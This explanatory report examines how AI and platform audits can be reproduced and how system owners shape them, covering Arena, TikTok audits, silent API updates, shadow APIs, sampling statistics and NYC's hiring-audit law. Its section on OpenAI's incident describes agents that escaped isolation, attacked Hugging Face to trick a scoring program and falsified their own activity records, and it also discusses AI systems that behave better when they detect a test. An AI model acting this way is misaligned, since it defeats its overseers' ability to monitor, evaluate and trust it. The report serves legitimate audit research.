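In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' feedback. By June 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the December rate. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if a few large ones left. On 8 October 2026 Arena announced it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

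Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. This gives Arena a financial reason to avoid rules that would drive them away, such as a requirement to publish every private score. Arena also sells information that can help a developer please Arena's voters, which could give paying companies an advantage even if Arena never changes a score. The study by Singh and colleagues ended before the paid service began, so it can't show whether payment affects the ranks.

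Arena also has its own products to promote. One is Max, which sends each request to the model that seems best suited to it. Arena advertises that Max performs as well as the best models in Agent Arena, its own ranking of agents, at a 37% lower cost.

Arena presents itself as the solution to a conflict of interest. In its funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company argues that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it is taking on this role. Arena also points out that it has published its ranking software and some of its data so that anyone can audit the results.

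Few companies offer that much openness, and Singh and colleagues could not have done most of their study without it. But outsiders can't use the software to find out which private variants a developer withdrew or what a customer paid for. In May 2025 Arena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from that July, so that others could reproduce it, but under its current policy it promises only "a fraction of the data".

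## Making an audit repeatable

Even if Arena published every vote, outsiders could check only its calculations. They would need to collect new votes to find out whether other people would prefer the same models.

Researchers call a result "reproducible" in at least three situations. In a reanalysis, someone runs the original code on the saved data and gets the same numbers. In a repeat test, someone sends the same inputs to the same version of the system and gets similar outputs. In a follow-up, someone looks for the same behaviour at a later date, in another country or in another product.

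If auditors save and share their data, others can always reanalyze it, because they don't need the system to do so. Repeating the test requires the owner to keep the same version running, which outsiders can rarely confirm. Anyone can attempt a follow-up, but a different result is hard to interpret because the system, its users or its content may have changed, or the original result may have been due to chance.

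### Repeating the TikTok audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits that used test accounts. Those audits, mainly one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and others, examined which user actions, such as liking a video, following its creator or watching for longer, most affect the videos TikTok recommends. The attempt took five months and about nine person-months of work.

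The team couldn't redo the original calculations. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of the database, and the link to the other study's code didn't work. The team also didn't have the videos that the original accounts had seen. Without them, it couldn't tell a change in TikTok's algorithm from a change in the videos people were posting.

An exact repeat was impossible too, because more than three years had passed. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the new study alone, and each time the team had to fix its program. About one video in four was now an ad and one in 20 a live stream, far more than before. Some of the original accounts had looked for videos about a sports event that was now long over, so the team chose broader interests, such as food, pets and films. TikTok banned test accounts in Italy so quickly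 that the team dropped the country. The team also corrected a mistake in the older work, where some accounts had watched videos on their supposed interests for less time than other videos.

The team therefore ran a follow-up with a modified design in January and February 2025. It used pairs of new accounts, in which one account performed the action under study and the other didn't. Each account was meant to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions.

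| Finding | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching an account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Action with the most influence | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Watching beyond 75% of a video's length | Little further effect | Strong effect at four times the length |
| Similarity between feeds of accounts that behave identically | 35% | 10% |

Only the share of matching videos clearly held up. The fall in similarity may be smaller than it looks, because Mosnar and colleagues elsewhere give 25% to 38% for American control accounts.

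The evidence for the new ranking of actions is also weak. When accounts watched chosen videos for longer, their feeds diverged from their partners' by only one or two percentage points, and most scenarios had just one pair of accounts. The team later requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. If TikTok's algorithm never received those likes and follows, the audit couldn't have measured their effect.

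The choice of measure mattered as well. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, the feeds of American accounts were roughly ten times as similar to each other as to most feeds from other countries. Under a looser comparison, they were 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most feeds from other countries. Location mattered under both measures, but its apparent effect was much larger under the strict one.

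The team ran some scenarios twice with fresh accounts and found no significant differences. This makes it less likely that chance explains the disagreement with the older audits, but it can't separate changes at TikTok from changes in the method. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, another test-account audit from 2025, warns that its code may stop working as the platform changes. The videos an audit collects will probably remain useful for longer than its code.

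### Silent updates

An auditor can easily send the same text to a language model's API again under the same model name, but that name may not refer to a fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Such a name is an alias, which the provider can point at a new model at any time. A snapshot is a single version that is supposed to stay the same.

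The model behind an alias can change greatly within months, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT's models respond to a simulated user with delusions or conspiracy beliefs, in 20-turn conversations that each began with one of 14 messages. In August 2025, the model named "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing. In October, it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The August results came from another project, SpiralBench, so differences in how the two groups ran the test may have contributed to the change. But GPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, which makes that explanation less likely.

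Users who see the word "latest" can at least expect changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) in the reply. They flagged a change only when these probabilities moved far outside their usual range.

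Researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a one-in-five chance of changing during a three-month audit.

No provider confirmed a particular change. Two said they couldn't share details, although one, Nebius, added that it made changes regularly. Some of the changes may also have been harmless, because the method can detect a single step of extra training and can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Auditors can best use it to decide when to repeat their real test. Most could afford it at about 14 cents per endpoint per year, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, revealed the probabilities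 it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the replies, and reports a trial on 131 endpoints.

### Random and personalised outputs

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. At each step, the software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. But the probabilities also fluctuate, because providers process requests in batches, where the other requests slightly affect the calculation, and may send the next request to a different machine. Some providers let users set a seed, which makes the random choices repeat. Abraham and Bucknall point out that neither setting stops a provider from replacing the model with a new version.

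Auditors therefore need to know how much a system's answers vary when the system itself hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on 2023 models in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. With that much variation, a few changed answers a month later mean very little, as did the different Arena scores for identical copies of a model.

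Running a test twice on the same day is a simple way to measure how much a chatbot's answers vary between runs. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots rated the same items twice a day in autumn 2026. After 25 days, four chatbot configurations' scores for presidential actions had drifted by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any single day, their scores differed from other models' by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The models were still distinguishable, but someone who tested one in October and another in November could mistake much of the drift for a difference between them.

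Auditors of personalised systems can run several identical accounts at once. In studies of real users, the users may change too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that the chatbot's behaviour drifted over four weeks. The researchers checked whether people had begun to bring it different problems and found no detectable shift in how vulnerable the users seemed, though users in the same category might still have disclosed more over time.

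### Finding out which model answered

A service may also choose a different model for each request, a practice called routing. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock, which can predict how well several related models would answer a prompt, choose one by quality and cost, and tell the customer which model it used. The paper proposes "route receipts" to make such records normal.

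Chat apps are harder to test than APIs. ChatGPT's router moves some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, and Kirgis and colleagues found no way to test this automatically at scale. They also found large differences between the app and the API. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, so an API audit would have greatly underestimated how often app users got that advice.

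Even when a company discloses its routing, auditors can get different scores depending on how they count the rerouted answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it on about 8% of tasks. Anthropic's coding app noted the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers could easily miss it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from another tester, Vals AI, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93% and came second when Opus could answer the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. When Vals counted those questions as failures, Fable scored 56% and came 94th. Both scores are correct, but an auditor would need to know how Vals handled the blocked questions to repeat either one.

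The unit of measurement matters too. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This doesn't show that rerouting became rarer, because the 8% figure is a share of tasks and can't be compared directly with a share of tokens.

Resellers add another risk, because they may serve a different model from the one they name. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise models by their answers to 55 questions. They then sent the questions to ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the replies from OpenAI's own API, and between 13% and 97% of those from each of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5.

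*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of model access that often serve countries where the developers don't sell it. These resellers' addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. The team examined 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Some of the 187 papers may therefore attribute results to the wrong model. Reanalysing the papers' data would give the same numbers and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

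But a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a provider cheated. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, but warns that a provider's hidden instructions can make the right model look like the wrong one. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing an endpoint with a single copy of the model can also mislead auditors, because an honest provider may run the model differently. For example, providers can store a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that text alone could sometimes distinguish two providers that served the same model at different precision. Any such difference can change the result of a repeat test, whatever the reason for it.

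### How much evidence is in 500 outputs

Suppose an auditor collects 500 replies from a chatbot and finds that 12% are failures. A month later, a second run of 500 has 8%. To see whether chance could explain the improvement, the auditor divides the difference by its standard error, using the average failure rate of 10%:

z = 0.04 ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 2.1

This is above 1.96, so at the usual 5% level the chatbot seems to have improved. But the formula, like the one for choosing the size of a first test, assumes that the replies are independent of one another. Suppose each run consisted of 25 prompts, each sent 20 times. Some prompts are much harder than others, so replies to the same prompt tend to fail or succeed together.

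In the extreme case, each prompt either always fails or never does. Then the 60 failures in the first run come from three prompts, and the 40 in the second come from two. The apparent improvement is a difference of one prompt in 25, which could easily happen by chance if the auditor wrote new prompts for the second run.

Real replies usually fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.3, the variance of the failure rate increases by a factor known as the design effect:

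design effect = 1 + (repeats per prompt − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

Each run of 500 replies contains about as much information as 75 independent ones. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 6.7 (500/75), or about 2.6, so z falls from 2.1 to 0.8. A gap at least this large would appear more than 40% of the time even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

More repeats would add little. With this correlation, 25 prompts can't provide more information than about 83 independent replies, however often each prompt is repeated, and five repeats of each already provide as much as 57 would. An auditor with a budget of 500 queries would learn much more by writing more prompts and sending each one fewer times.

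Reusing the same 25 prompts in both runs also helps, because a hard prompt is then hard both times. The auditor calculates the change for each prompt and tests whether the average change differs from zero. If the chatbot had improved equally on every prompt, z in this example would be about 2.5. But that result would apply only to those prompts, and a company that had seen them might have fixed only the chatbot's responses to them.

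The same problem arises whenever outputs come in groups, such as videos in one feed or turns in one conversation. Kirgis and colleagues graded more than a thousand replies, but based their margins of error on the variation between conversations. They had 14 conversations for each model and interface, so these margins were more accurate, and much wider, than margins based on the number of replies would have been.

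### What to save

Most of these failures are easier to diagnose if the auditor has saved the right information. A minimum record has eight parts.

| Part of the record | What to save | A problem it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The exact model name in each reply, the provider and the time | One API name gave opposite results two months apart |
| Full inputs | Every message or action in order, including any hidden instructions the auditor set | The TikTok papers left out how long some accounts had watched |
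| Settings | Temperature, seed, tools and the rule for fallback models | Fable scored 93% or 56% on the same questions |
| Account state | Age, location and history, checked against the platform's own records where possible | TikTok's records lacked many likes and follows |
| Raw outputs | Every reply, refusal and error | MonitrLLM lost 12 transcripts when their links stopped working |
| Scoring code | The program, and the version of any AI judge | Two hashtag measures gave very different effects of location |
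| Raters' instructions | The full guide and each person's separate marks | Two people's grades for the same ChatGPT replies had a correlation of only 0.41 |
| Exclusions | Everything the auditor discarded, and why | The Instacart organisers left out more than half of the submissions |

Some of this material is private, so auditors may have to share the full record only with researchers who agree to protect it. This still allows reanalysis, but by fewer people.

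Open test software can save much of the record automatically. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log of each run with the model's name, the settings, every message and the score for each item. Another auditor can then apply a new scoring rule to the logged outputs without querying the model again. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, stores each test as a file that specifies the prompt wording, the scoring method and a version number. It can also save every prompt and answer if users switch this option on.

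Each program logs its results in its own format. A shared format gives results from different programs the same fields, so a reader can see whether two scores came from the same questions, settings and scoring rule. This would help explain conflicting scores like those Hugging Face found.

Neither the software nor a shared format can verify what a provider reports. If a reseller labels a cheaper model "gpt-5", the log will record "gpt-5". These programs also can't preserve a TikTok feed or bring back a version that its owner has retired, and complete logging doesn't make up for a small sample, such as 25 prompts.

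### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

A complete record includes the questions, but publishing them can ruin the test. Developers collect training data from the web, so a future model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Its score would then rise without any improvement in the model. A system's owner could also fix only the published cases, such as the enquiries used to test the letting chatbot for discrimination.

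If an audit's questions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the wording is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the scoring favours one company. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a model through its owner's API means sending them to the owner. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them, so it got no result for that model.

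One compromise is to release the questions after the results. The auditor can first publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. When the file comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the questions haven't changed. Delayed release allows a full check, but errors may stay hidden for months while people rely on the scores. The auditor also can't safely reuse the questions once they are public.

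Another option is to replace the questions each round and publish the old ones. This makes rounds harder to compare, since a model might score higher only because the new questions are easier. Testers can estimate the difference in difficulty by running an older model on both sets, as long as someone still offers that model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon listed its version until September.

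A custodian can instead keep one set of questions secret for years, run them for everyone and let a few outside experts inspect them. That makes scores easier to compare over time, but everyone else has to trust the custodian and the experts. Model owners can also still see the questions when the custodian uses their APIs. A secure enclave like the one Anthropic and the UK institute tried in 2024 could prevent that, but only if the owner agrees to use it.

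The best choice depends on how hard the questions are to replace. For a test of discrimination, an auditor can publish the method and easily generate new names and enquiries each time, so others can check almost everything. Expert questions about biological weapons are expensive to write and dangerous to publish, so a custodian makes more sense for them.

### What a company's own staff can repeat

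A company's staff can avoid many of these problems by saving a system's weights, hidden instructions and safety filters, so that they can run the same test on the same system a year later. After a repair, they can run the old and new versions side by side and be confident that the repair caused any consistent difference. Outsiders can do this with a model they have downloaded, but almost never with a commercial service.

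Companies seldom publish the record of this work. Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine developers publish about the models they offer through APIs. Seven gave numerical safety results, but only Anthropic identified a fixed version that it had tested and that customers could use. Even so, some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores among several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offered dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI had tested.

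None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that a reply came from the version described in the safety report. One researcher did all the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so some individual scores are debatable. But both researchers searched specifically for exceptions to this finding and found none.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already provides at least part of the solution by labeling each version with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. A developer could name the tested version in a system card at almost no cost, though it might reasonably object to the expense of running every old model indefinitely.

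## How the owner of a system can shape its audit

When a developer doesn't say which version of a system it tested, outsiders have to guess. Owners can also influence an audit more directly by choosing who does it, what the auditors may ask, which version they test, who gets paid and what is published. Owners often have sensible reasons for these choices, but the choices can still change what an audit finds.

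### OpenAI's terms for METR

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the researchers' findings and the terms they worked under.

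| Term | Reason or basis | What it kept out of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Only events from 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI said that a model first gained control of a shared software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | The agents' unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| Seven questions about the agents and their task | An agreement of 29 July | Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI investigated it |
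| No queries to the main model involved | OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either | New experiments on what made the agents behave this way |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Mostly intellectual property | All but 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some details of the main model's training |

Six of the seven questions closely matched ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question could shift blame from the company to the test, but it was worth asking because ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

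The most serious gap concerns the safeguards, because the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why its monitoring failed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself. METR's team didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

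### What METR could still establish

Even within these limits, the investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises, but the agents had already worked out how to generate those. A few considered alerting a human, but the investigators found none that tried.

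Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described those instructions, which told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The instructions make it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of each message's author. They found it for only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen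 by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators could link 99 to an agent in the larger set.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in at least 96 transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for extending a planned two-day visit to six days and for providing the data. But an owner that stopped after the first selection, even without meaning to hide anything, would have given auditors a much less complete picture.

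The investigators had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one summary, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious file change as routine work. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out.

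The investigators accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the model. Their report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers judge the gaps, but they still have to trust the investigators about what was removed. On the discussion site LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was posted, one commenter accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

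### Systems that recognise a test

METR's team studied records of the agents' past actions, so the agents couldn't have adjusted their behaviour for these particular auditors. An auditor who sends new queries has less protection against this, because a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. It identified a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American limit by 15 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed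 technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same reassuring result. An AI service could also treat auditors differently from other users. Its owner could send auditors' queries to another model or change the replies, or a single model could respond differently when it detects signs of testing. Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming more aware of evaluations, so this last case can happen without the owner intending it.

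### What black-box tests cannot rule out

Suppose the letting agency from the earlier example runs two chatbots, a fair one for auditors and an unfair one for customers. The auditor receives replies only from the fair chatbot, so the results are the same as an honest agency's would be. Sending ten times as many queries would only measure the fair chatbot more precisely. The rule that N clean queries imply a violation rate below about one in N therefore holds only if the system treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's.

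An owner that alters individual replies is easier to catch because the alterations can contradict each other. Le Merrer and colleagues describe such a check for "fairwashed" explanations, which are false reasons that make a discriminatory decision look acceptable. Suppose a chatbot tells Lakisha that it refused her a viewing because of her income. An auditor can't disprove that explanation from her case alone. But if Emily makes the same enquiry, states the same income and gets a viewing, income can't be the whole reason. If the chatbot answers partly at random, the auditor would have to repeat the pair of enquiries many times.

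This check fails if the owner's story is consistent. A separate fair chatbot would give no contradictory replies, and the probes that Goyal and colleagues tested would probably not detect it either.

### Checking against users' records

The auditor can get around this problem as the researchers in West Virginia did, by comparing the test with ordinary use. Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits*. In their study, the auditor gets most of the data through an interface the owner provides and collects a smaller amount from the public site to check whether the two agree.

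A small number of records can be enough. Suppose the customers' chatbot offers viewings to 30% of group A and 25% of group B, and the agency wants an audit to show 30% for both. It has to change at least one reply in 20 to group B. If the chatbot always gave the same reply to the same enquiry, the auditor could ask customers in group B for their conversations and send the same enquiries through the audit interface. Each comparison would have a 5% chance of exposing a changed reply, so for k comparisons:

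chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 59 conversations, the chance is 95%. But most chatbots vary their replies, so one mismatch would prove little. The auditor would have to compare the rates of offers in the two sources, and telling 25% from 30% takes about 1,250 conversations from each.

Bourrée and colleagues found that the method depends on knowing how closely the two sources should agree. If the chatbot personalises its replies, or the agency updated it between the customer's enquiry and the auditor's, the answers will differ even if the agency is honest. The auditor also needs to get the records directly from customers, because an owner willing to falsify replies could also falsify its logs.

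### What a cryptographic proof adds

Cryptography can rule out a swapped model without relying on samples. The owner first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The owner then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, a small file that lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced that reply from that input, again without seeing the weights. If the customers' and the auditor's replies all have valid proofs for the same commitment, the owner can't have used two models.

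The owner would have to produce proofs for customers' replies as well as the auditor's, because proofs for the auditor's replies alone would not cover what customers receive. This takes a lot of computation for large models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A proof also covers only the parts of the system the owner committed to, so a filter or hidden instruction outside those parts could still differ between the auditor and customers.

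A cryptographic proof can expose a swapped model, but detecting a model that behaves better during tests requires a comparison with ordinary use. In the Volkswagen case, the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a proof that the program hadn't changed would have been valid even though they behaved better during tests.

### Facebook's feed in 2020

An owner can also change an audit's results without treating the auditor differently, by changing the system for everyone during the study. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported one of the largest experiments on a social media feed, run with Meta's cooperation. It included more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and ran from late September to late December 2020. Some users got a feed that showed the newest posts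 first, while the others kept Facebook's usual algorithm. People with the newest-first feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

Meta introduced emergency changes around the November election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined separate Facebook data and found that the share of misinformation people saw fell by about a quarter after these changes. Because these were emergency measures, they cast doubt on many readers' conclusion that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

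The changes affected the comparison because they altered the usual algorithmic feed far more than the feed sorted by time. Suppose untrustworthy sources supply 4% of the time-sorted feed and 3% of the algorithmic one, so the algorithm reduces such content by a quarter. If an emergency measure lowers the 3% to 2.25%, the algorithm appears to reduce it by 44%, but the reduction will return to a quarter when the emergency ends.

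Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that their paper had already acknowledged that a different algorithm might produce different ones. Their experiment fairly compared two feeds during those three months, but it can't show what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues had no randomised groups, so some of the fall they measured may reflect what people were posting after the election.

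Meta had a good reason for the changes, and there is no sign that it made them to influence the study. But the researchers couldn't freeze the algorithm, and only Meta had a full record of the changes. Michael Wagner, an outside academic who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but titled his assessment *Independence by Permission* (2023), because the researchers depended on Meta for the data and for knowledge of how its systems worked.

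### Paying for an audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 gives owners a different kind of influence. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

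The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at 0.4 times the rate of men can comply by publishing that figure.

The employer, or the company that sells the tool, chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in either company, but the audit fee doesn't count as one. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient.

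Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer can skip the audit by saying that its managers make the real decisions, and nobody outside can see how much weight those managers give to the tool's score.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers may have used no such tool, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or broken the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. The public therefore can't use the law to find out how many of the 95% of employers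 for whom no audit report was found were violating it.

In a related set of interviews, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided, on legal advice, not to publish it. This is a rational choice for a company with a bad result, because the city's fines start at $500, while a published ratio of 0.4 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the full set of audits would.

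Official checks have done little to fill the gap. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported finding at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a program they don't know exists, and the department had received only two complaints in about two years.

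### Control over publication

An owner that hires an auditor can also influence how the public hears about the result. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit the software, and announced in 2021 that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Critics pointed out that ORCAA had examined only one use of the product, the assessment of early-career applicants.

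A company's own researchers can face similar obstacles. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings, such as the number of jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR. According to WIRED, an OpenAI executive told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also an actor in the world and responsible for outcomes. This responsibility is a reasonable argument for working on solutions, but a weak argument for withholding evidence that people need them.

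Two Google researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left the company after a dispute over a paper they had written with others on the risks of large language models. Google objected to the paper in late 2020, saying that it ignored relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Both had helped write the 2020 procedure for internal audits illustrated with invented photo booths, which relies on staff being able to report what they find.

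### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Six weeks after METR's report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said an inquiry had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not give details.

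Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, denies that they leaked to the press and says that they followed the working norms of the time. The three fear that colleagues no longer know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

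Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a rule about them while doing useful safety work. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a clear rule or punished conduct it had previously accepted. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts an earlier, similar dispute, in which OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially in large part for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him that it fired him instead of warning him because of a memo he wrote about its security.

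Whichever account is right, the dismissals could affect later audits. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data and where it might be incomplete. Nothing suggests that the researchers held back. Staff may be more cautious with the next investigators, who would have no way to measure what they weren't told.

### Outsiders' own interests

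Independent auditors have interests too, and METR's team was unusually open about theirs. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say they still stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI.

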